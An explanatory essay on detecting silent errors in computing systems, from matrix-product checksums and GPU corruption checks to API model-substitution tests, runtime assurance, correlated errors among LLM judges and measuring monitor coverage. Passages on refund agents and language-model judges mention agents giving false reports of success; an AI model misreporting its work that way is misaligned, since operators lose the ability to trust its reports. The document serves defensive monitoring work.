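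1. Bx = (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15)
2. A(Bx) = (11 + 30, 33 + 60) = (41, 93)
3. Cx = (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94)

The second numbers differ by 1, so the second row of C contains an error. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes a further check, with x = (1, 2), that can find the column. A(Bx) is now (63, 143) and Cx is (63, 145). The difference of 2 is twice the earlier one, so the error is in the second column. This works if the row has only one wrong entry.

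Multiplying two n × n matrices in the standard way takes n³ multiplications, and checking the product once takes about 3n². If n is 4,096, the check adds less than 0.1% to the arithmetic, although moving the numbers around the chip also takes time.

With x = (1, 1), the check misses errors that cancel out within a row. If the chip had returned (42, 51) instead of (43, 50), the row would still have added up to 93. In the 1970s, the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that random numbers solve this problem. Each entry of x is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Let D = C − AB be the table of errors, and suppose it has an entry d in column j that isn't zero. For that row, the two sides of the check differ by:

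d × xⱼ + the contribution of the other columns

Whatever the other columns contribute, this total can be zero for at most one of the two possible values of xⱼ. A single check therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, and k checks with fresh random numbers all miss it with probability at most (1/2)ᵏ. For 20 checks, this probability is less than one in a million.

Unlike the coverage of a chip's self-test, this guarantee holds for every pattern of errors, including those from faults that nobody anticipated. But it assumes that the arithmetic is exact and that the check itself runs correctly. It also doesn't cover the inputs A and B, so if a fault has corrupted one of them, the check will still pass as long as the multiplication is correct.

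### Why rounding causes false alarms

Real chips round their results, so the check can find a mismatch even when nothing is faulty. For example, bfloat16, a 16-bit format commonly used to train language models, keeps about eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can store only even numbers. If the correct entries in a row are 257 and 261, the chip stores 256 and 260, and the check compares their sum, 516, with the expected 518.

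The software therefore has to tolerate small differences. The traditional limit on these differences depends on n, the number of products the chip adds up for each entry, and u, the relative size of a rounding error. The theory behind it requires n × u to be at most 0.01. For n = 4,096, n × u is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16 it is about 32, so the theory gives no usable limit. Khosla (2026) notes in *Calibrating the Checksum* that this is why Ma and colleagues tested their check on defective machines in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, the check had raised alarms on healthy machines.

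Khosla instead measured the rounding differences in 20,000 fault-free multiplications and set a limit that should produce one false alarm per million multiplications. He then flipped bits in the results and recorded how often the check detected the errors.

| Bits flipped | Coverage with one flip | Coverage with four flips |
|---|---|---|
| Upper exponent bits | 83% | 100% |
| Lower exponent bits | 69% | 98% |
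| Sign bit | 78% | 100% |
| Upper digit bits | 5% | 12% |
| Lower digit bits | 0% | 0% |

As errors increase, the check is more likely to detect large ones, but it still misses the smallest. Lowering the limit wouldn't help, because these errors are smaller than normal rounding differences. The figures come from artificial errors on one older GPU model, so they don't measure what share of real defects the check would catch.

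Details of the program can also reduce coverage. An earlier version of Khosla's check added all the rows into a single total before comparing, and missed every flipped sign bit. His analysis code had a different bug. When an error was so large that the check had no valid number to compare, the test for "above the limit" came out false, and the program recorded no fault. This bug understated the coverage for some kinds of error by up to 14 percentage points.

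Even one false alarm per million multiplications is too many for a large cluster. If 10,000 GPUs each did 100 large multiplications a second, they would produce a false alarm every second.

### Continuous checks during training

The system that Lei and colleagues built for ByteDance uses two steps to limit false alarms. A light check picks out suspicious calculations during training. The software repeats these later and reports a fault only if the repetition confirms one.

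For matrix products, the light check compares Cx with A(Bx), but with less rounding. A GPU usually adds up the products in 32-bit arithmetic and rounds to bfloat16 only when it stores the result. ByteDance's software calculates the check from the 32-bit totals, before that rounding. When the researchers injected errors about as large as the typical difference between the two 32-bit sums, this version caught nearly all of them. A check based on the rounded results did as well only when the errors were roughly 10,000 times as large, and it never located a fault in production.

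Another check tests attention, where the weights that each token gives to earlier tokens add up to 1. In the backward pass, the software uses these weights to divide each token's gradient among the tokens it drew on, so the shares should add up to the original gradient. With a gradient of 10 and weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the shares are 2, 3 and 5, which add up to 10. If a fault changes the last weight to 0.6, they add up to 11. The check also catches many errors in the earlier steps that produced the weights, but it misses any error that leaves the weights adding up to 1.

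The third check uses work that the GPU repeats anyway. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again when it needs them. ByteDance's system takes a short fingerprint of the results each time and compares the two. Because the calculation is identical, the fingerprints must match exactly, so rounding causes no false alarms. This check found 12 of the 18 incidents in ByteDance's deployment. It covers more parts of the model than the other two checks, which ran on only a sample of calculations to save time.

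Both calculations run on the same GPU, however, so a defect that produces the same wrong number twice will go undetected. The defects that Lei and colleagues found were all irregular, which suits this method, but this may be because the method is better at finding irregular defects than regular ones.

When one of the first two checks flags a matrix product as suspicious, the software saves the relevant row of the inputs and the result. It repeats the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be waiting for other GPUs to finish, and compares the two results bit by bit. To keep the number of repetitions manageable, the software doubles the limit for flagging a result after each suspicious one, and lowers it again after a period without any. If a GPU makes many large errors, its limit could therefore rise so far that smaller errors go unflagged.

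A separate warning partly makes up for this by comparing GPUs that do the same kind of work and flagging one whose difference is far above that of the others, for example a million times the level that 90% of them stay below. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs that proved to be faulty. Three came from different GPUs at the very start of training, when unusual values are normal, so they were probably false alarms.

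The whole system slowed production training by 0.86%. On a job with 10,000 GPUs, that equals the work of 86 GPUs. Running the matrix checks on every calculation instead of a sample slowed training by up to 2.6% in tests. The system also caught a software bug that wrote data to the wrong place in memory, because the repeated calculation no longer matched the original.

### Repeating the work on other hardware

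To catch a GPU that makes the same mistake every time, the software has to compare it with a different GPU. The system that Zheng and colleagues describe, also at ByteDance, does this in four steps:

1. After a loss spike, crash or other suspicious event, it goes back to a saved checkpoint and divides the cluster into two halves, each with complete copies of the model.
2. Both halves process the same data, usually for fewer than 100 steps. The software compares fingerprints of the values that GPUs pass to each other.
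3. If one group of GPUs disagrees with the rest, the software removes it, and training resumes on the others.
4. The software replays the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, compares all the intermediate results, and traces the first difference to a particular GPU.

If the two halves disagree, engineers run a third copy on spare machines to break the tie. The method fails if every copy makes the same error, in which case engineers have to use machines they already know to be sound.

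The comparison works only if healthy GPUs produce bit-for-bit identical results. They often don't, because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the chip works from left to right, because the format rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. If the chip does the subtraction first, the result is 1. The order can change when a network card fails and the GPUs switch to a different route for combining their gradients.

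ByteDance fixes the random numbers, the version of each calculation and the order in which GPUs combine results. It does this during all training, not just during replay, so the replay matches the original run. Zheng and colleagues report that this changes the time per step by less than 0.01% and reduces debugging time by 70%.

How closely to inspect the replay is a harder choice. The researchers measured the cost of comparing results at different points.

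| Where the software compares results | Slowdown | Coverage | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where GPUs exchange data | 4.3% | 5.65% | The faulty GPU |
| After every layer | 36.6% | 22.6% | The GPU and, in part, the faulty calculation |
| After every calculation | 683.9% | 73.8% | The GPU, the calculation and the first wrong values |

Coverage here seems to mean the share of intermediate results that the software compares, not the share of faulty GPUs it finds, since even the option with the least overhead can identify a faulty GPU. An error tends to spread to later results, so the software can often detect it at the next exchange of data. The system therefore starts with the low-overhead comparison and uses the high-overhead one only on the suspect group.

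In tests, the system detected 91% of injected faults, after an average of three steps. Watching the loss detected 16%, after an average of 127 steps. In production, though, the replay begins only after something looks wrong, and many corrupted runs look normal. Rare errors also take a lot of computing to reproduce. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a fault visibly affects one step in 10,000, finding the faulty GPU with standard replay methods could take as much computing as training about three complete models.

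Replaying the same program on other hardware won't reveal most software bugs, because both copies contain them. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a suspect run with a reference run that does the same mathematics but may use an older release, a different version of a calculation or different training software. It finds the first point at which the results differ by even one bit.

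Engineers could instead accept results that are nearly equal, but Zhou and colleagues argue that no single tolerance works. A difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a model's raw scores but indicate a serious bug when it appears in the loss. In one training run on about a thousand GPUs, an alert appeared after more than 3,000 steps, and expert developers spent five days on it without success. The cause was a timing bug that changed a few rows of one table. When the loss first diverged from that of a correct run, the difference was about 0.00001.

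Before making an exact comparison, engineers have to remove harmless differences, such as the order of the training data. They leave any remaining variation visible and treat it as a possible bug. ByteDance has used the system to diagnose 20 problems in production.

### Scheduled hardware tests

Replay requires a job to repeat, but an operator can also test chips regularly, whatever the chips are running. Meta does this with two programs, Fleetscanner and Ripple. Fleetscanner, the slower one, tests machines while they are out of service for maintenance, such as a repair or firmware upgrade. Ripple's tests last only milliseconds to seconds, so they can run alongside normal work.

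A frequent, light test can find faults as quickly as a rare, thorough one. Suppose an operator tests each machine every T days, and each test has an independent chance c of catching a particular fault. If the fault appears at a random time, the average delay before the operator finds it is:

T × (1/c − 1/2)

A perfect test run every 60 days finds a fault after 30 days on average. A lighter test run every three days, with only a 10% chance of catching the fault each time, takes an average of 28.5 days. But the lighter test will never find a fault it doesn't trigger, however often it runs, so Meta has a reason to keep both programs.

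Meta's third program, Hardware Sentinel, looks for clusters of software exceptions, a method that worked well on Meta's machines but poorly on ByteDance's GPUs. It runs no tests, so it takes no time away from other work.

Meta also tests whole training clusters. Before trusting a cluster, engineers can run a few steps of a model they know trains well and check that it behaves as expected. A pass shows that the cluster handles those particular numbers correctly. Another method repeats randomly chosen steps of a real job on separate "shadow" machines and stops training if the results differ. If the software repeats one step in 100, it takes about 100 steps on average to catch a GPU that corrupts every step, and about 100,000 steps to catch one that corrupts one step in 1,000. Meta warns that this method needs extra machines and large changes to the training software.

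### Checking the outcome

Even if every component passes its own check, the final result may be wrong. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) gives the example of copying a file between two computers. The disks, memory and network may each check their own data, but the file can still change as it moves from one to another. The only sufficient check is to compare the finished copy with the original, usually using a checksum (a short number calculated from the whole file).

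"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the network checked data on every link between its relay computers. One relay occasionally swapped two neighbouring bytes while copying data in its memory, about once in every million bytes. The link checks didn't detect the errors because the relay calculated a fresh checksum after each swap. Over time, the fault damaged parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to correct their files by hand from old printouts.

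Saltzer, Reed and Clark still saw a use for checks on individual parts, which can save time. Suppose a file travels in 1,000 packets, each with a 1% chance of damage. The chance that the whole file arrives intact is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. A system that checked only the finished file would have to resend it thousands of times, while one that checks each packet can resend just the damaged ones. By the same reasoning, error-correcting memory is worth having even though it can't show that a model's answer is right.

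For an agent that handles refunds, the operator can check the payment record instead of relying on the agent's closing message. Before the agent starts, the operator's software saves the required result, such as a single refund of $686 to a certain customer. After the agent finishes, the software looks up the payment record through its own connection to the database. It checks that the agent issued the required refund exactly once and that nothing else has changed.

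Checking the records of the system the agent was supposed to change detects a false report of success whether the agent misread a result, invented one or never tried. The check is also unaffected by how confidently the agent describes its work, which heavily influenced the scores of the language-model judges that Advani tested. In the experiment where a web page showed a forged confirmation of a product return, checking the shop's order records would have exposed the failure.

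The operator still has to decide when the task counts as finished. A refund recorded in the payments database may later fail at the customer's bank. Waiting for the bank's confirmation would catch this, but it could take days, and the agent might process many more refunds in the meantime. As in the agent benchmarks, database checks can pass an agent that broke a rule along the way, and they suit refunds better than open-ended work.

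### Known-answer tests on a live service

A provider can mix questions with known answers into its customers' requests. The best questions are ones that a healthy system almost always gets right, because then even one wrong answer deserves investigation. If the normal accuracy on a question is 80%, a few extra mistakes are hard to distinguish from chance.

The rarer a fault is, the more test questions are needed to detect it. In 2025, a routing error at Anthropic initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model. If test questions had been misrouted at the same rate, independently of each other, the company would have needed about 370 of them for a 95% chance that at least one reached a wrong server. If a wrong server gave bad answers to only three in ten questions, the company would have needed about 1,250 for the same chance of seeing at least one bad answer.

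Sending a few test questions directly to every server would find a broken server sooner. But these tests might have missed the routing error, because they bypass routing and the servers could have been working as designed while receiving requests meant for other servers. A provider therefore needs to send some test questions along the same route as customers' requests and some directly to each server.

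Known-answer tests, like hardware self-tests, can miss a fault that their questions don't trigger. They can also pass without running the model if the service stores answers to frequent questions and returns an old, correct one. Changing the questions regularly reduces this risk, but the provider then has to establish the correct answers to the new questions.

### Tests by customers and other outsiders

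Customers can't inspect a provider's servers, but they can test whether the model behind an interface has changed. Researchers have recently made such tests much cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some services also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over several requests and measure how far the averages have moved:

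S = (1/n) Σ |average log probability before − average log probability after|

Here n is the number of different tokens that appeared. To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, the software shuffles the "before" and "after" replies together many times and recalculates S each time.

The researchers tested this on 290 altered versions of five small models. The changes included brief extra training, random noise and the removal of some weights. The table shows the AUROC of three methods and the estimated cost of hourly checks at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

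| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The cheapest test did best because almost any change to a model shifts its probabilities a little, even if its answers to algebra questions stay the same. The researchers then monitored 189 live interfaces every hour for over four months. They found at least 36 likely changes, including 11 among the 71 interfaces they tracked at a provider called Chutes. The test's main drawback is that it needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the interfaces they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return them.

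A later test needs only the model's text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two possible first words are almost exactly tied. They exploit the temperature setting, T, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The model divides each score, zᵢ, by T before the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

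pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

If two words have equal scores and no other word comes close, each has a 50% probability at any temperature. If a change to the model then raises one score by 0.01, that word's probability rises to only 50.2% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. At the lower temperature, a model that chose each word about half the time now chooses the same one nearly every time.

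To find suitable prompts, the researchers send random short inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce different answers. They found at least one such prompt for 78% of 131 live interfaces. They then record 50 answers to each prompt as a reference. Each later check sends five prompts three times each. In tests on altered models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, compared with 0.61 for the next-best text-only method at the same cost.

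The researchers also ran the test daily on 53 live interfaces for 23 days, and it flagged eight lasting changes. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its public change log that it had replaced one of these models with a larger one. For most of the others, outsiders can't tell whether the test was right.

Both tests compare a service with its own past. A customer who suspects that a reseller has supplied the wrong model from the start needs a reference from a trusted source. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask models to choose from a list of letters, numbers or colours. Models favour different options, so the pattern of choices can help identify the model. Each audit compares 250 answers with stored answers from the official service and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. The researchers tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models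 for another and report high detection rates.

That test has a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, so a customer who ran it every day on an unchanged service could expect about 18 false alarms a year. A change in settings can also trigger it even if the model is the same. Miao and colleagues point out that a customer can't tell from the answers alone whether the cause is a substituted model or something else in the service, such as a hidden instruction.

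These tests show that a model behaves differently, but not whether it has become worse, so an improved model would raise the same alarm. If the fault was already present when the customer recorded the reference answers, a match shows only that the fault is still there. The tests are also poorly suited to faults that affect few requests. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server, a check that sends 15 requests has only an 11% chance of reaching it.

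*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Test prompts that look like ordinary requests make this harder. An honest provider has no reason to do this, but it could still treat test requests differently by accident if they take a different route from normal ones.

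### Treating silence as a fault

Many monitors send a message only when they find a problem, so the absence of a message can mean either that the system is working or that the monitor is broken. With a watchdog timer, the system must instead reset the timer at regular intervals. If it fails to do so, separate equipment restarts the system or switches it off.

A watchdog timer detects only failures that prevent it from being reset. One that accepted heartbeats from Azure's cut-off virtual machines would not have gone off. The software could instead reset the timer only after finishing real work or answering a test question correctly. Similarly, an operator can count an agent's task as unfinished until the database check confirms it. If the check crashes, the task then stays open instead of counting as a success.

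A longer time limit reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real failures. Suppose the network loses 1% of heartbeats at random. If the watchdog acts on a single missing heartbeat, one in every 100 heartbeats will cause a false alarm. If it waits for three missing heartbeats in a row, the chance of a false alarm at any given point falls to one in a million, but a real failure takes about three times as long to detect. Waiting helps less on an overloaded network, where heartbeats tend to be lost several at a time.

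### Handing control to a simpler system

Some systems can't be restarted while in use, such as a self-driving car that has to keep steering. For these, engineers use runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified controller takes over from a complex one that they can't fully verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that this is done while the system runs because no amount of testing and verification beforehand can guarantee that a system with learned components will only meet situations its designers anticipated.

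The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor can switch based on the vehicle's state, so it doesn't need the high-performance controller to report its confidence or anything else.

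Take a car that travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If handing over control takes half a second, the distance it needs to stop is:

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

The monitor therefore has to switch to the safe controller, which only brakes, before an obstacle is less than 50 metres ahead. If it waited for the complex controller to make an obvious mistake, it might be too late to stop. The engineers don't have to predict what could go wrong inside the complex controller, because the rule is the same for a hardware fault, a software bug or a badly trained model.

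The calculation depends on measuring the distance correctly, so the monitor won't switch if the sensors miss the obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the same architecture to perception, so that the safety part also covers how the car detects its surroundings. It notes that duplicating a component offers weaker protection, since the copies can share a design fault.

If the limit is too cautious, the car will keep braking for no good reason. *Synergistic Simplex* mentions an earlier design that reduces unnecessary switches by letting the safe controller pass limited information to the complex one. False alarms can be dangerous if the fallback carries risks, as when Amazon's health checks removed so many working servers that the rest couldn't handle the load.

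*GURU* extends the idea from single controllers to engineering work by groups of AI agents. The agents propose solutions, a validated conventional program provides the trusted alternative, and fixed rules decide between them. This works only for tasks that a conventional program can do acceptably well, such as calculating an orbit. Where no such program exists, as with most open questions people ask a language model, the fallback may have to be withholding the answer or passing the question to a person.

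## How independent a monitor is and what it misses

A monitor can use a completely different method from the system it watches and still fail along with it if the two share something else, such as a sensor. For example, if a car's backup controller uses the same camera as the main controller and the camera misses an obstacle, the backup can't stop the car in time.

| What they share | How a problem can escape the monitor |
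|---|---|
| Hardware | A GPU makes the same mistake twice, so a comparison of its two results finds no difference |
| Power or cooling | An outage stops both the service and the program that would have raised the alarm |
| Code | A replay on another machine repeats the same software bug |
| Training data | A second language model has learned the same wrong answer |
| Inputs | Both controllers rely on the same faulty camera |
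| Definition of success | An agent and its checker both count a refund as finished before the bank has paid it |
| An owner who gains from good news | A provider decides whether to report its own incident |

Most monitors share something with the system they watch, such as hardware or training data, but each shared element matters only for certain faults. A language model that checks another model's answers on the same GPU could miss a hardware fault. One that runs on separate hardware but learned from the same text could miss a factual mistake.

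Moving a monitor to another data centre gives it separate equipment, but its owner can still switch it off or withhold its alarms.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables a component and the check meant to catch its faults, or several backups at once. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because one type of vibration affected all three parts of a system with two backups.

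Safety engineers use the beta factor, β, to measure the share of a component's failures that come from causes that also affect its backups. It ranges from 0, when the components fail independently, to 1, when they always fail together.

The same calculation works for faults that a check misses. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of faults. If they miss faults independently, the second check misses 10% of the faults that got past the first, so 1% of all faults escape both. If β is 0.1, a tenth of each check's misses have a cause that affects both checks:

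1. Faults that both checks miss for a shared reason: 0.1 × 10% = 1%
2. Faults that each check misses for its own reasons: 10% − 1% = 9%
3. Faults that both checks happen to miss for their own reasons: 9% × 9% = 0.81%
4. Total that escape both checks: 1% + 0.81% = 1.81%

A fault that gets past the first check now has an 18% chance of getting past the second, instead of 10%. The table shows the results for other values of β and with a third check of the same quality.

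| β | Faults that escape two checks | Faults that escape three checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

When β is 0.1, at least 1% of faults will go undetected no matter how many of these checks the operator adds. Replacing one check with a different kind may therefore catch more faults than adding another copy.

The value of β also depends on which faults occur. If errors are rising because of a defect that neither check can detect, β rises too, and any earlier measurement of it will be too low.

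### Programs by different authors

N-version programming applies the idea of backup parts to software. Several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This works well only if the teams make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other and accepted only programs that passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their results with a reference program's.

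Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong result when a computer rounds the numbers. The students can't all have picked up these mistakes from the same teacher, because the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities.

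Algirdas Avižienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the programming had been too casual, the task too small and the testing inadequate. In their own study of six programs, they removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argue that the important question is whether programs fail on the same inputs, and that their critics hadn't tested this. Different faults can cause failures on the same input. They also argue that the critics' 64-page specification dictated so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. A NASA study of 20 programs, which used methods much like the critics', also found that failures were not independent. The reply gives only one side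 of the dispute, although it quotes the critics at length.

After accepting their six programs, the critics found five more faults by testing, and two of those were identical. These numbers are tiny, but they fit Knight and Leveson's suggestion that testing tends to remove unusual mistakes and leave common ones. The people who write the tests may overlook the same things as the programmers.

One of the critics' objections is more convincing for monitoring than for voting. They argued that a group of programs gives a wrong answer only if the programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it gives no answer. But a monitor only has to raise an alarm, and it can do that whenever two programs give different wrong answers.

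Voting still made the programs much more reliable. Knight and Leveson's figures imply that a single program failed about 700 times in a million tests on average, and a group of three failed about 40 times. If the failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed about once.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used the same specification with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. In 121 of the 210 pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. Different agents had written the two programs in 87 of those 121 pairs.

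Many of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a much smaller improvement than with the students' programs. Part of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program that accounted for more than half of individual failures.

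The pattern is similar for other tasks. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five programs, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Using different prompts made almost no difference.

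### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers to ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

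Models can be expected to give some of the same wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* and still found more shared failures among 38 models than chance would produce.

Tieman and Markou also measured how similar the models' writing was by testing how much one model's text helped a compression program shorten another's. The excess of shared failures was 48% lower among the pairs with the most different writing than among those with the most similar. Operators could perhaps use this measure to choose a checking model, but Tieman and Markou didn't test whether that improves the checking.

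Shared mistakes limit the value of asking many models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the correct answer was often outvoted.

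A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth. If the errors of each pair of judges have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.4), or about 2.1, independent votes, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 2.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar result, with a panel of nine models carrying about 2.2 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 among leading models from different companies, about the same as among models within Google's Gemini family.

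*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent votes.

Adding weaker models to a panel can help if they make different mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, six leading models were worth 1.88 independent votes, and adding five models with publicly available weights raised this to 3.83. But a panel with more independent votes wasn't always more accurate, because the weaker models also made more mistakes.

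Suppose an operator uses one model to check another. The checker answers each question itself and raises an alarm if its answer differs. If the first model makes 1,000 errors, and the checker gets half of those questions wrong too, giving the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it misses 300 errors and catches 700. If the questions become harder and the checker gets 80% of them wrong, with the same 60% rate of matching answers, it misses 480 out of every 1,000 errors. The share of errors it catches falls from 70% to 52% as errors become more common.

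Kim and colleagues found this kind of bias when they used models as judges. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underestimated that of stronger models, because it rejected right answers that differed from its own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that the more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own work and most from being checked by a model from a different family.

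Shared knowledge is less of a problem when the fault is in the hardware or the serving software. If a broken server inserts Thai words into English answers, a model on a working server should notice them, even if both models learned from the same data. Language-model judges did badly at detecting agents' false reports of success, but that doesn't mean they would do badly at spotting garbled text.

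### Measuring what a monitor misses

An operator can measure a monitor's coverage by planting known faults and counting how many it catches. If it catches 40 out of 50, its estimated coverage is 80%, but with so few faults the true figure could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. Even if it caught all 50, its coverage could be as low as 94%.

If the monitor catches 80% of the planted faults and finds 120 real ones, the estimated total of real faults is 120 / 0.8 = 150, so it has missed about 30. This assumes that real faults are as easy to detect as planted ones. If the monitor catches only 40% of real faults, the total is 300 and it has missed 180. Engineers tend to plant the kinds of faults they already know about, so this method can easily overestimate coverage. The operator also has to repeat the test as the system changes, and record the planted faults in order to remove them all afterwards.

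Another method needs no planted faults. It compares two monitors, in the same way that ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by tagging some animals and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose monitor A finds 40 faults, monitor B finds 30, and 20 of these are the same:

1. B found 20 of A's 40 faults, so B's estimated coverage is 50%.
2. B found 30 faults in total, so the estimated number of faults is 30 / 0.5 = 60.
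3. Together, the monitors found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different faults.
4. They therefore missed about 10.

The estimate is reliable only if the monitors find faults independently, and shared blind spots make it too low. Suppose one monitor finds 40 faults and the other finds 30, with 20 found by both, which gives an estimate of 60 faults in total. If there are 40 more faults that neither monitor can detect, the counts and the estimate stay the same, but there are really 100 faults and the monitors have missed 50.

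The estimate is also too low if both monitors can find any of the faults but find the same ones easy. If there are 80 faults and independent monitors find 40 and 30 of them, the expected overlap is 40 × 30 / 80 = 15. If the easy faults raise the overlap to 20, the estimate falls to 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Monitors that specialise in different faults make the estimate too high. If one looks mainly at memory and the other at arithmetic, they might find only five faults in common, and the estimate would rise to 240. The estimate is most useful when the operator knows why the two monitors agree or disagree.

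ByteDance's records show why the overlap matters. The checks that Lei and colleagues ran during training found 13 faulty GPUs, and other methods found one that those checks had missed. If the other methods had also found 12 of the 13, the estimated total would be about 14 faulty GPUs, so the checks would have missed about one. If the other methods had found only one of the 13, the estimate would be 26, so the checks would have missed half.

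An operator can also take a random sample of cases in which no monitor raised an alarm and check them against the best available ground truth. If a sample of 300 contains no faults, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all cases without an alarm are faulty. This method can reveal faults that every monitor misses, but it takes a lot of work if faults are rare.

### False alarms and faulty reference tests

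Adding a monitor usually increases the number of false alarms. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks a day and gets 500 of them wrong. Each of two independent checks catches 90% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 2% of the correct tasks.

| When the operator reviews a task | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One check raises an alarm, and there is no second check | 450 | 1,990 |
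| Either check raises an alarm | 495 | 3,940 |
| Both checks raise an alarm | 405 | 40 |

The second row shows 45 more errors caught than the first, but also 1,950 more false alarms. If each review takes ten minutes, those false alarms add 325 hours of work a day. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also start to dismiss real ones.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and switched the signals to red if their results differed. A false alarm delayed a train, but a missed error could have caused a collision. An operator can probably tolerate more false alarms if each one pauses a customer's refund for review than if each one shuts down a training run on thousands of GPUs.

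Reference tests can cause false alarms too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used to compare coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems and found that at least 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole set. Still, an agent that solved every problem correctly could have failed the tests for dozens of them.

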